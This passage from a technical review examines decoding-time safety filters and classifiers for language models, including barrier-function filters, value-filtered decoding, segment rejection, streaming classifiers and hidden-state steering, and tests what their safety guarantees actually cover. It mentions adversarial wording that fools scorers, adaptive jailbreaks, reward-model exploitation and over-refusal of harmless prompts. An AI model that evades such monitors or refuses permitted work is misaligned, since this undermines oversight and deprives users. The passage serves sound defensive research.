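| 5 | Multi-step CBF-LLM | 0.00 | 0.727 | 0.419 |
| 5 | Blockwise best-of-K | 0.00 | 0.701 | 1.05 |

With two candidates, best-of-K left 15 of the 50 texts (30%) non-positive. With four candidates it left one, and with five it left none. Chance would produce roughly these results. If half of all blocks were acceptable, two draws would both fail a quarter of the time, and five draws would all fail only about 3% of the time. The minimum score therefore matters most when the operator can generate only a few candidates. The filter's counts of zero non-positive texts are less informative, because a text that passes the test after every block must end with a score of at least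 zero, and the same function probably judged the finished texts.

Best-of-K took about twice as long as the barrier method. It should be at least as fast, because it generates exactly K blocks, while the barrier method generates at least K and often more. Miyaoka and Inoue don't explain the difference, which may come from how they programmed the two methods. For the barrier method, the time per token rose almost in proportion to K, while naturalness hardly changed.

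In the single-step test, filtered text scored between 0.32 and 0.36 for naturalness, and even unfiltered text scored only 0.375. Every naturalness score in the block test is far higher, and the paper does not explain the gap. The barrier method favours likely text twice, which might make its output smoother, but best-of-K doesn't do this and its lowest score is still 0.592. Something else must have differed between the two tests, so we can't tell from their scores whether looking ahead makes text more natural.

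### Rejecting whole segments

CARDS, described earlier in a token-level form, originally tested longer pieces of text (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*). It used ordinary reward models, which are unreliable on arbitrary fragments, so it cut the text where a phrase or idea seemed to be complete.

To find these places, the program measures the model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy, −Σ P[t] ln P[t]. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. For the four words that might follow "The film was" in the first example, it is 1.19. Entropy tends to be lower in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one, so the program ends a segment whenever the entropy reaches a set level. It also ends any segment that reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens.

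The reward model then scores the response up to the end of the segment. The acceptance rule is the one described earlier for the token-level form, with a threshold that rises in a straight line towards the reward the operator wants for the finished response. If the threshold starts at 5 and the target is 8, it is 6.5 halfway through. The language model rewrites a rejected segment from the same starting point.

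Li and colleagues compared the cost with that of other methods on responses of 128 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Tokens the model wrote, per response | Reward-model runs, per response | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 complete responses | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| ARGS, which scores 40 candidates per token | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 |

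CARDS took about a third as long as the others because it avoids both extremes. But it still generated 6.5 tokens for every token it kept, and the comparison doesn't include a model that simply writes one response.

The gain in safety was small. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama's rate of harmful responses fell from 100% to 93%, and on a second set it fell from 96% to 91%. The average reward rose much more, as expected, since the same reward model had selected the segments. For Mistral 7B, the reward rose from 5.05 to 12.49, while GPT-4's rating of the same kind of output rose only from 7.05 to 7.65. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a method like theirs can exploit flaws in the reward model.

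They also claim that a reward model stays accurate on segments cut this way, and they found a strong correlation between the reward for a partial response and the reward for the finished one. *TreeBoN* (2024), which describes a rival tree-search method, disputes this. It found that for responses longer than 128 tokens, the reward after the first third had little correlation with the final reward, even when the cut came at a natural break. Both findings could be right, since far more remains to be written after the first third of a long response than after the later segments of a short one. The evidence for segment tests is therefore stronger for short responses than for long ones.

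Other methods keep several unfinished responses at once. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes a version of chunk-level beam search in which the model extends each unfinished response with several fixed-length chunks and a reward model guides which ones to keep. The search can therefore keep an opening that looks slightly worse and judge it once more of the response has been written.

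### Checking at fixed intervals

In *STARS*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) object to ending segments where the model becomes uncertain, because a model can be confident and wrong. If it invents a citation and fluently elaborates on it, the entropy stays low and no check happens until the whole passage is finished. STARS instead checks every 15 or 30 tokens, however confident the model is.

They also object that segments of different lengths slow down batch processing. A server usually handles many requests together, and the whole batch has to wait for the longest segment before the reward model can run. With fixed intervals, every request reaches its check at the same time. In a test with 64 requests at a time, the ordinary model produced 210 tokens per second, CARDS produced 120.5, and STARS produced 185 with checks every 15 tokens or 195 with checks every 30.

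Quamar and colleagues found that each rejection under CARDS wasted 45 tokens on average. Li and colleagues suggest a limit of 32 tokens per segment, so a single rejection should waste no more than that. Quamar and colleagues may have run CARDS without the limit or counted consecutive rejections as one, either of which would make CARDS look more wasteful.

Quamar and colleagues conclude that fixed intervals give about the same quality. GPT-4o judged STARS better than or equal to the ordinary Llama model on 60.2% of 300 prompts, compared with 64.5% for CARDS. The figures for Mistral were 64.5% and 69.8%. With so few prompts, these differences of four or five points could be due to chance, though both favour CARDS. In the speed test, where the score is labelled "win rate" instead of "win-tie", STARS scored 51.2% and CARDS 51.5%, so neither did noticeably better than the ordinary model. Li and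 colleagues reported 99% for CARDS in a similar comparison judged by GPT-4, so the size of the benefit seems to depend heavily on the evaluation.

### Deleting text and changing the context

Resampling a rejected segment works only if the model has a reasonable chance of generating an acceptable one. If each attempt has a 99% chance of being unsafe, the model needs 100 attempts on average, because each attempt starts from the same text and so has the same probabilities. Some methods therefore change the model's input before resampling.

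*CARE* (2025) holds the newest tokens in a fixed-size buffer, where a guard model checks them. If the guard model finds harmful content, the program empties the buffer and asks the language model for a short critique of what it had just written. The critique goes at the start of the buffer, and the model continues from there. If the buffer holds 40 tokens and the critique takes up 15, the model writes 25 more. If the critique is longer than 40 tokens, the program keeps only the first 40.

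The critique makes the model more likely to change direction, but unlike plain redrawing, it doesn't produce the smallest change that satisfies the test. The model is now responding to a different text, so its probabilities may change in ways unrelated to safety. The critique also takes up space that would otherwise hold the answer.

RAIN, an earlier method, has the model repeatedly evaluate its own text and rewind to try again. In Quamar and colleagues' comparison, it matched or beat the ordinary Llama model on 55% of prompts, about the same share as ARGS.

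An operator who wants to rewind has to decide how much text to hold back. A larger buffer lets the filter undo more, but the user waits longer to see anything. If the buffer is small, the words that caused the problem may already be on the user's screen. In the complaint example, a filter that can delete only the second token has to keep "Look" and continue from it.

### When nothing passes

Sooner or later every candidate will fail. A filter can then keep searching, accept the best of the failures or stop.

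Both versions of CBF-LLM keep searching, and the multi-step version has no limit on the number of blocks it draws. If one block in a hundred passes and K is 5, the model generates about 500 blocks, or 1,500 tokens, to add three tokens to the text. If no block can pass, the program never finishes. An operator would have to add a limit and decide what happens when the filter reaches it.

Value-filtered decoding has such a limit, and falls back to the highest-valued candidate if all 40 fail. Einbinder and colleagues give the fallback rate for several settings, each defined by the share of safe responses that the operator allows the filter to change:

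| Permitted false interventions | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 45% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 65% | 9.5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 85% | 68.0% | 6.5% | 7.5% |

Einbinder and colleagues don't define the fallback rate, but their standard errors match those for a proportion of 200 responses. The rate is therefore probably the share of responses that used the fallback at least once, rather than the share of tokens. Einbinder and colleagues advise against the 85% setting because it does little to preserve the baseline model's behaviour.

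One fallback makes another more likely. With an exact value function, the next token's value on average equals the current value. If the current value is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, tokens that reach the threshold have at most 20% of the probability and may have none. The filter then chooses the highest value among 40 candidates at every step until the text recovers, so it acts like token-level best-of-K. On HH-RLHF this didn't visibly harm safety. The judge rated 96% of responses harmless at both the 65% and 85% settings, although the fallback was seven times as common at 85%.

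Whether the least bad candidate is acceptable depends on the goal. If the goal is a cheerful tone, one flat sentence matters little, and breaking off the reply would be worse. But when a filter is meant to withhold dangerous instructions, the highest-valued of 40 bad candidates may still be the next step in them. In that case the operator is better off stopping the reply.

### Classifiers that halt the response

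A streaming classifier checks the response as the model generates it and can stop generation at any token. It doesn't supply replacement text, so the operator has to decide what the user sees instead, usually a short refusal.

Researchers normally count a response as flagged if the classifier triggers even once, as *NExT-Guard* (2026) does in its comparisons, so small error rates per token add up over a response. If a classifier wrongly triggered on one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would halt about 5% of harmless 500-token responses. Real errors cluster in particular responses, which lowers the figure, but a streaming classifier's error rate per token must still be far lower than the error rate per response of one that judges only the finished text.

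Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a streaming version that labels each token "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The operator decides whether controversial text counts as a violation. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tests both settings on users' prompts, using the non-streaming version. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the largest model scored 81 when controversial prompts counted as safe and 69 when they counted as unsafe. On Aegis, a dataset with a stricter policy, it scored 76 when they counted as safe and 91 when they counted as unsafe. Many false alarms are therefore disagreements about the policy, which a more accurate classifier wouldn't remove.

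The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 82.0 on English responses, compared with 83.9 for the largest, which has 8 billion. A much smaller classifier can apparently do nearly as well, at least on these benchmarks. F1 scores don't show how often a classifier would interrupt ordinary users, because benchmarks contain a much higher proportion of harmful text than normal traffic does.

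Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published figures from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of harmful and harmless topics. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the output during generation, so the system can halt a response partway through. In preliminary tests, Anthropic's researchers reduced false alarms by finding topics on which the classifier refused too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining the classifier.

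This first version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 3,800 extra refusals in every million conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement describes this rise as not statistically significant. Both increases were still large enough to limit this version's use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which has two stages. A classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic. If it flags an exchange as suspicious, the system passes that exchange to a more powerful classifier instead of refusing it. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra compute but doesn't affect the user. If the powerful classifier took 40% as much compute as writing the response, running it on everything would add 40% to the total, but running it on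 the most suspicious 2% would add only 0.8%.

For the first stage, the researchers trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the numbers the language model has already computed while writing. Einbinder and colleagues' value function uses the same kind of numbers, but with a small network instead of a weighted sum. Smoothing the probe's score over 16 tokens makes one odd word less likely to trigger the probe. The researchers found that the errors of a probe and a separate text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, so each catches more of the other's mistakes when the two are combined.

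*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system refused 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. If some of those refusals were justified, the false-refusal rate is lower. The system used one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, cites several earlier studies in which a two-stage system kept most of a large classifier's accuracy while using little more computation than a probe.

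These refusal rates are far below the 5% to 85% of safe responses that Einbinder and colleagues allowed their filter to change, but the figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic's come from everyday traffic, where very few requests come near a forbidden topic, while Einbinder and colleagues used prompts chosen to provoke unsafe answers. A false alarm from a halting classifier also takes away the whole answer, while one from a token filter may only replace "advice" with "tips" and leave the answer useful.

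## What the safety guarantees cover

Miyaoka and Inoue write that the barrier rule guarantees that the text always stays in the safe set. The short proof depends on three conditions, and ordinary use can break each of them. The guarantee for value-filtered decoding concerns how responses end on average. Other methods control the numbers inside the model, and their guarantees cover those numbers, not the output text.

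### Applying the rule repeatedly

Let h₀ be the score of the starting text and h_k the score after k more tokens. If the first token obeys the barrier rule, h₁ is at least γh₀. If the second obeys it too, h₂ is at least γh₁, and therefore at least γ²h₀. Continuing in this way gives

h_k ≥ γ^k h₀

If h₀ is zero or more, the right-hand side is never negative, so the text is in the safe set after every token. Control engineers call a set with this property forward invariant. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021) gives the same argument in one line, with the signs reversed so negative scores are safe.

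The right-hand side is also a lower bound on the score, and it shrinks exponentially, as *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out for robots. The table gives this bound for a text whose score starts at 0.5.

| Tokens added | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 30 | below 0.000001 | 0.0006 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
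| 300 | practically 0 | practically 0 | below 0.000001 | 0.02 |

In Miyaoka and Inoue's experiments, the model added at most 30 tokens. At γ = 0.8, the floor after 30 tokens is about 0.0006. With their sentiment function, a text at that level might score 0.4003 for positive and 0.3997 for neutral, which is barely on the safe side. To keep a 300-token response above half its starting score, γ would have to be about 0.998. That is very close to γ = 1, where their filter rejected by far the most tokens.

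Real scores may stay well above the floor, since the rule does not push them down. But a plain threshold at zero also keeps every text in the safe set, so the barrier rule adds only the floor to the guarantee. The floor adds very little for a response of ordinary length.

*Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) lets γ vary from step to step, so the floor is the starting score multiplied by every γ used so far. Five tokens at 0.8 followed by 25 at 0.99 would leave a floor of 0.13, about 200 times as high as the floor after 30 tokens at 0.8. Miyaoka and Inoue keep γ fixed throughout a response.

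### If the text starts outside the safe set

The first condition is that the text starts inside the safe set, which Miyaoka and Inoue ensured by their choice of openings. A real user might ask a neutral question, such as "What time does the museum open?", which their scoring function would place outside the safe set before the model had written anything. A toxicity filter would have the same problem with a user who quotes an insult and asks how to reply.

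The inequality still holds when h₀ is negative, but then it only requires the score to recover gradually. If h₀ = −0.40 and γ = 0.8, the score must be at least −0.32 after one token, −0.26 after two and −0.0005 after 30. This minimum approaches zero but never reaches it, so a response could obey the rule at every token and still finish outside the safe set.

Subtracting a margin from h gives a safe text more room, and it would also help here. If the filter applies the rule to h − 0.1, the same text has to be back in the safe set by the eighth token. This makes the requirement at each step stricter, so fewer tokens can meet it.

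### If no token passes

The second condition, that some token always passes, is part of the definition of a control barrier function, as in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*. An engineer can sometimes verify this condition from a robot's equations of motion, but Miyaoka and Inoue don't prove it for their sentiment function. At γ = 1, a text that scores 0.95 needs a next token that keeps the score at 0.95 or higher, and the vocabulary may not contain one.

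If no token passes, CBF-LLM keeps searching forever. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the filter never adds a forbidden token. A fallback that accepts the best failing token would break the chain of inequalities. If that token takes the score below zero, the filter is in the same position as if it had started from unsafe text.

Miyaoka and Inoue mention a softer requirement, under which each token only has to satisfy the rule with probability δ. The guarantee is also lost under this requirement. If δ is 0.9, the chance that all 30 tokens satisfy the rule could be as low as 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

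### If the classifier is wrong

The third condition is that the score is correct. If the classifier's score can be off by up to η, a filter that keeps the measured score at zero or above guarantees only that the correct score is at least −η, which may be outside the safe set. Enforcing a margin larger than η keeps the correct score positive, as *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* shows for its own filter. For example, with a margin of 0.10 and an error of at most 0.04, the correct score is at least 0.06. The barrier rule's floor is only 0.0006, so an error of 0.001 could make the correct score negative.

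When the classifier misjudges a fragment, the error doesn't build up from token to token, because CBF-LLM scores the entire text again at each step. The error may make the filter reject a good token or let the text get worse. But the finished response also has to pass the test, so the filter can't deliver a finished text that the classifier rates as negative.

Readers may judge that text differently from the classifier, and nobody knows η for readers. In the 2025 experiments, one passage at γ = 0.2 offers no praise beyond mentioning having read a lot of somebody's work. The classifier kept it in the safe set, though few people would call it positive.

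Miyaoka and Inoue also had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that had no part in the filtering, rate the positiveness of the output from 0 to 10, then divided the ratings by ten. The unfiltered texts averaged 0.242. The filtered texts averaged between 0.350 and 0.385 at the five settings from γ = 0 to γ = 0.8, with no steady rise, and 0.660 at γ = 1. By this measure, the filters made the texts more positive, but most settings raised the average only about a sixth of the way from the unfiltered score to the maximum of 1, even though the sentiment function classified the filtered texts as positive.

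GPT-5-mini's instructions were to look for positive words and consider how often they occurred, so a bland but friendly text would get a low rating. The low ratings therefore don't mean that most of the filtered texts were negative. The ratings measure how positive a text is, whereas the theorem covers only which side of a boundary it is on.

A person who wants forbidden output can also search for wording that the scorer misjudges, and the proof gives no protection against that.

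### Expected safety under a value function

Einbinder and colleagues prove that value-filtered decoding with an exact value function produces a safe finished response to any prompt at least as often as the baseline model does. This holds even if the prompt's own value is below the threshold c.

The main step is that removing the lowest-valued tokens cannot lower the average value. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Their probability-weighted average value is 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 removes the third token, which raises the average to 0.79.

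V assumes that the baseline model writes the rest of the response alone, so the proof also has to account for the filter's later interventions. Let V_c(x) be the probability of a safe ending if the filter stays on. For a finished response, V_c and V are the same, because both equal the label, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. Working backwards one token at a time,

V_c(x) = Σ P*[t] V_c(x ⊕ t)
≥ Σ P*[t] V(x ⊕ t)
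≥ Σ P[t] V(x ⊕ t) = V(x)

where P* is the filtered distribution. The first inequality uses the result already established for texts one token longer, and the second is the removal of low-valued tokens. Since every accepted token has a value of at least c, V_c is also at least c after each one. This floor stays at c however long the response is, unlike the barrier rule's.

The assumptions imply a much stronger guarantee. If V were exact and some token always passed the filter, every response would be safe. The exact value of a finished response is 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so any threshold above zero would reject the token that completes an unsafe response. In the tests on HH-RLHF, the judge rated 93.5% of filtered responses harmless at a setting where about 4.5% of responses used the fallback. Even if all the fallback responses were unsafe, about 2% of responses were unsafe without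 using the fallback. Errors in the learned value function probably explain these, though they are only about four of the 200 responses.

Einbinder and colleagues assume that some token passes at every step. With an exact V, this assumption can fail only at the first token, for the reason given earlier. The result about averages still holds when the filter uses its fallback. The chosen token's value may be below c, but it is never lower than that of the first of the filter's 40 candidates, which is an ordinary draw from the baseline model. If the first candidate passes, the filter chooses it. If it fails and a later one passes, the chosen token has a higher value. If all 40 fail, the filter picks the one with the highest value.

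These guarantees depend on V being exact. A filter with a poor enough value function could make the output less safe than no filter would. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have true values of 0.9 and 0.4, but the learned function rates them 0.45 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 then rejects the safer token, and expected safety falls from 0.65 to 0.40.

That didn't happen in the noise experiment described earlier, where the share of harmless responses stayed above the baseline model's on every dataset and at every noise level, though the narrowest gap, 89% versus 86% on BeaverTails, is within the margin of error.

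### Steering through the first token

Some researchers apply control theory inside the model. Each token in a text has a hidden state, which the model's layers update one after another. Attention, a part of each layer, makes each token's state depend on the others. After the final layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's state.

In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada of the University of California, Los Angeles, treat the model's layers as moments in continuous time. They add one token before the prompt, and a controller can steer that token's state as it passes through the model. A classifier scores how toxic the sentence would be if the next token predicted by the last state were added. The barrier function h is a toxicity limit minus that score.

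The controller can influence the last token only through attention. Pushing the first token therefore changes how fast h is changing, but doesn't change h directly, much as a car's pedals change its speed and only through that its position. An ordinary barrier rule limits how fast h may fall, which the controller cannot adjust at that instant. So the method adds a second barrier function,

h₁ = dh/dt + κh

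and keeps h₁ from falling too fast as well. A positive h alone is no longer a safe start. If κ is 0.5 and h is 0.2, h may be falling at a rate of at most 0.1. At 0.15, h₁ is −0.05, so the guarantee doesn't apply even though the predicted text is still within the toxicity limit.

The theorem also has two technical conditions. First, near and beyond the edge of the guaranteed region, some small change in the last token's state must always change the toxicity score. Otherwise, the controller would have no direction in which to steer. Second, the first token must be able to move the last one in every direction. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada prove that, for any given state, the second condition holds for almost every choice of attention weights.

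*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* points out that "almost every" is weaker than it sounds. For any fixed number y, almost every number w differs from y, yet every w equals some y. Similarly, a particular trained model could fail the condition at some states it reaches. To rule that out, somebody would have to check the model's own weights over the whole region where it operates.

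The paper contains no experiments and leaves the design of the controller to others. Its guarantee covers the path of the last state through the layers. Ordinary generation then picks a token at random, so the resulting word may differ from the one the classifier considered.

### Enforcing a margin

Singh, Singh, Tiwari and Fujisawa keep this continuous model in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, released in October 2026, and replace the barrier function with a barrier Lyapunov function. One version is

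B(h) = ln( h / (h − ε) )

where ε is the margin. With ε = 0.1, B is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 4.6 at h = 0.101, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0.1. A controller that keeps B finite therefore keeps h above the margin. The operator also chooses a target level for h, above the margin, and whenever h is below the target, the excess in B must shrink exponentially. They prove that h never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower.

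The starting state must again meet a stricter condition than having a positive score. With a margin of 0.1, a target of 0.3 and the other settings used in the paper's simulation, a state at h = 0.2 qualifies only if h is rising at a rate of about 0.12 or more. The proof also requires a smooth classifier, a controller that updates at every instant and no limit on how strongly the controller can act. The guarantee holds only while the state stays in a region where the first token can influence the score.

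The filter was tested on a transformer with two tokens and a single attention head. Each token is a point on a circle, and toxicity depends on the angle between the second token and a fixed safe direction. With the settings used, the safe set is everything within 60 degrees of that direction, and the margin reduces the limit to about 53 degrees. The 150 trials measured how close each path came to the boundary.

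| | Ordinary barrier filter | Barrier Lyapunov filter |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach, in units of h | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials that left the safe set | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that breached the 0.1 margin | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Average control effort | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The median path's largest deviation from the safe direction was about 33 degrees with the new filter and 55 degrees with the ordinary one. Staying further from the boundary took 56 times the control effort, and two of the 150 trials (1.3%) still breached a margin that should be impossible to breach under the theorem. A likely reason, according to the paper, is that the simulation updates the controller at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates, but no test with shorter intervals has confirmed this.

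They then disturbed the controller's input in the most harmful direction. With a disturbance of up to 0.10, the state left the safe set in 18% of trials with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary one. At 0.20, the rates were 65% and 78%, so much of the benefit was lost. They tested the filter without the extra tightening that their theory recommends for known disturbances. They make no claims about deployed language models, and a two-token model on a circle would be weak evidence for any.

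### Barriers on hidden states

Tran and colleagues apply their method, BarrierSteer, to real language models. They run a model on safe and unsafe responses, collect the hidden states at its twentieth layer, and train a small neural network to tell the two kinds apart. The network's output, b, is the barrier function. During generation, the method leaves a state unchanged if b is zero or more. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change to the state's movement that satisfies the barrier condition.

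To enforce several barriers, the method merges them into a single smooth function that is never higher than the lowest of them:

B = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κb_i)

With barriers at 0.3 and 0.1 and κ = 10, B is 0.087, which is below both barriers. Keeping B at zero or above therefore keeps every separate barrier at zero or above. The merged form also has a simple formula for the correction. Computing the correction took 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on the smallest model, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP, a similar method that has to search for each correction.

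The theorem guarantees that the rule keeps a state inside the safe region from leaving, and that the violation shrinks exponentially if the state is outside. The second guarantee is the relevant one because the method acts only once b is negative, when the state is already outside. At the default strength, α = 0.01, the violation is only guaranteed to shrink by about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens. The good test results below must therefore come more from how the correction works in practice, perhaps by cancelling movement further into the unsafe region, than from the guaranteed rate of recovery.

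The theorem also relies on a local approximation of how the hidden state moves, based on its last two values. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) analyzes the effect of such approximations in general. If an error in the model of the movement can lower the score by up to e at each step, the score may fall to −e/α. From that level, the rule allows the next score to be as low as (1 − α)(−e/α) − e, which is −e/α again. With e = 0.02, the limit is −0.1 for α = 0.2 but −2 for α = 0.01. A token filter avoids this problem because it can compute the exact text that each candidate token would produce.

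In an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Tran and colleagues described their method as "enforcing safety guarantees" and gave no conditions. By the International Conference on Machine Learning that year, they had made the guarantees conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended property. In the full paper, they add that the guarantees apply to hidden states and aren't strict guarantees about the generated text.

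Tran and colleagues tested four models on 80 harmful requests that were not used to train the barriers. The first column of figures gives the average across nine ways of disguising such requests, all of which also supplied training data. The second gives results for a method that adapts to the defended model and was not used in training. Figures are percentages, first without BarrierSteer and then with it.

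| Model | Harmful answers, nine known methods | Harmful answers, adaptive method | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

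The results for known methods are close to what a strict guarantee would give. The adaptive method better tests whether the barriers capture harm in general, and the results on it range from excellent on Llama 2 to poor on Gemma 2, where they also varied widely between training runs. On Llama 2, adding safety reminders to the prompt did about as well, at 2%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts to 68%.

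Tran and colleagues also trained 14 barriers separately, each on one category of risk, and tested them on Qwen2 with new requests from all 14 categories. The model gave harmful answers 22.8% of the time without a barrier, 4.7% on average with one barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 merged. Since a single barrier prevented most harmful answers across all categories combined, the barriers probably learn much the same general signal. The experiment shows that they can work together, but it isn't a hard test of combining conflicting goals.

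A stronger correction makes the model safer but less useful. On Qwen2, raising α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive method's success rate from 25% to 3%. It also increased refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 56% to 38%.

BarrierSteer halved Qwen2's maths score, although Tran and colleagues write that it maintains maths performance. Weakening the steering to a tenth of its default strength made no difference, and three other methods that alter hidden states during generation also scored between 12% and 13%. The strength of the steering therefore doesn't explain the loss, which may come from something in the test set-up that these methods share.

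## How often filters intervene and what that costs

A filter can meet its guarantee and still change far more text than it needs to. Its changes can make the baseline model's text less clear or less useful, because the scoring function covers only one goal. Miyaoka and Inoue want their filter to intervene weakly, and Einbinder and colleagues want theirs to leave safe responses alone. But the two groups count different things, so one count can be high while the other is close to zero.

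### Four ways to count an intervention

Miyaoka and Inoue count rejected candidates, the tokens that the filter tests and turns down. This count depends on K, the number of acceptable tokens the filter has to find before it stops, so it can change even when the rule is equally strict. In the five-token example at γ = 0.5, the rule allows A, B and E and forbids C and D. With K = 2, the filter accepts A and B and stops without rejecting anything. With K = 3, it rejects C and D before it reaches E.

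The probability removed at a step is 1 − Z, the total probability of the forbidden tokens (0.30 in the example), and it doesn't depend on K. It is also the chance that the rule forbids the token the model would have drawn, so it is closer to what a reader might notice.

The number of candidates a filter rejects can be a poor measure of how much probability it removes. Suppose a filter rejects seven candidates at each of 30 steps, each with a probability of 0.001. It makes 210 rejections, but about 81% of texts generated without the filter would contain none of the rejected tokens, so the filter could leave them unchanged. If it instead rejects one candidate per step whose probability is 0.5, it makes only 30 rejections but changes practically every text. CBF-LLM already has the probability of each token it rejects, so it could record the probability removed with almost no extra computation,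 but Miyaoka and Inoue don't report it.

Einbinder and colleagues measure the share of whole responses that differ from what the baseline model would have written. They also measure the share of safe responses that the filter changes, which is the rate of false interventions. Neither figure reflects the size of a change, so a swapped adjective counts as much as a completely different answer.

### One sentence, continued 100 times

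The claim that a barrier filter intervenes less than a plain threshold comes from the 2024 experiment described earlier. In that experiment, Llama 3 continued one sentence about a future researcher 100 times, with K set to 30. The last two columns of the table assume that every text reached the 30-token limit.

| Filter | Rejected candidates per text | Rejected per token added | Share of tested candidates rejected |
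|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold (α = 1, γ = 0) | 209.79 | 7.0 | 19% |
| Milder barrier (α = 0.8, γ = 0.2) | 137.90 | 4.6 | 13% |
| Stricter barrier (α = 0.3, γ = 0.7) | 161.59 | 5.4 | 15% |

The milder barrier rejected 34% fewer candidates than the plain threshold, and the stricter one 23% fewer. This is surprising because, for any given text in the safe set, the barrier rule forbids every token that the plain threshold forbids and often others. The reduction must come from the filters producing different texts, perhaps because the barrier rule keeps the text away from the boundary. The stricter barrier's higher count is consistent with this explanation, since the extra strictness can eventually outweigh the benefit of staying away from the boundary.

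Miyaoka and Inoue report averages without any measure of spread. The plain threshold and the milder barrier differ by about 7,200 rejections in total over all 100 texts. Since CBF-LLM searches as far down the vocabulary as needed, a few texts with very long searches could account for much of that difference. The single prompt is also unusual because it ends in "but" right after a compliment, which invites criticism at the first token.

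### Fifty openings from Reddit

The 2025 experiment used more varied text. It started from the 50 positive openings that Llama 3 had continued into non-positive text without a filter. Miyaoka and Inoue took each opening from the first five tokens of a randomly chosen Reddit post longer than ten tokens. K and the length limit were again 30. GPT-5-mini rated the output for naturalness and positiveness.

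| Setting | Rejected candidates per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 (plain threshold) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

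Compared with the plain threshold, the barrier rule rejected 19% fewer candidates at γ = 0.2 and 9% fewer at 0.6, but 27% more at 0.4 and 56% more at 0.8. There is no obvious reason why 0.4 should lead to more rejections than the settings on either side of it, so some of this variation is probably noise, but we can't tell how much without error bars. At γ = 1, the filter rejected about 350 candidates for every token it added, which was 92% of the candidates it tested.

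Only the γ = 0.2 setting did better than the plain threshold in both experiments. The claim of fewer interventions may therefore be true of a mild barrier, but the evidence doesn't support it for barrier filters in general. The 2025 paper doesn't repeat the claim.

These counts also don't estimate how often the filter would reject tokens in ordinary use, because Miyaoka and Inoue picked openings that the model had already continued in the wrong direction. The filter therefore intervened more often than it would on a random sample of positive openings.

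### The classifier's verdict and the judge's

The sentiment classifier rated every filtered text positive, while GPT-5-mini's ratings showed a much smaller improvement at most settings. By those ratings, only γ = 1 stood out, and the plain threshold did better than three of the four barrier settings from γ = 0.2 to 0.8.

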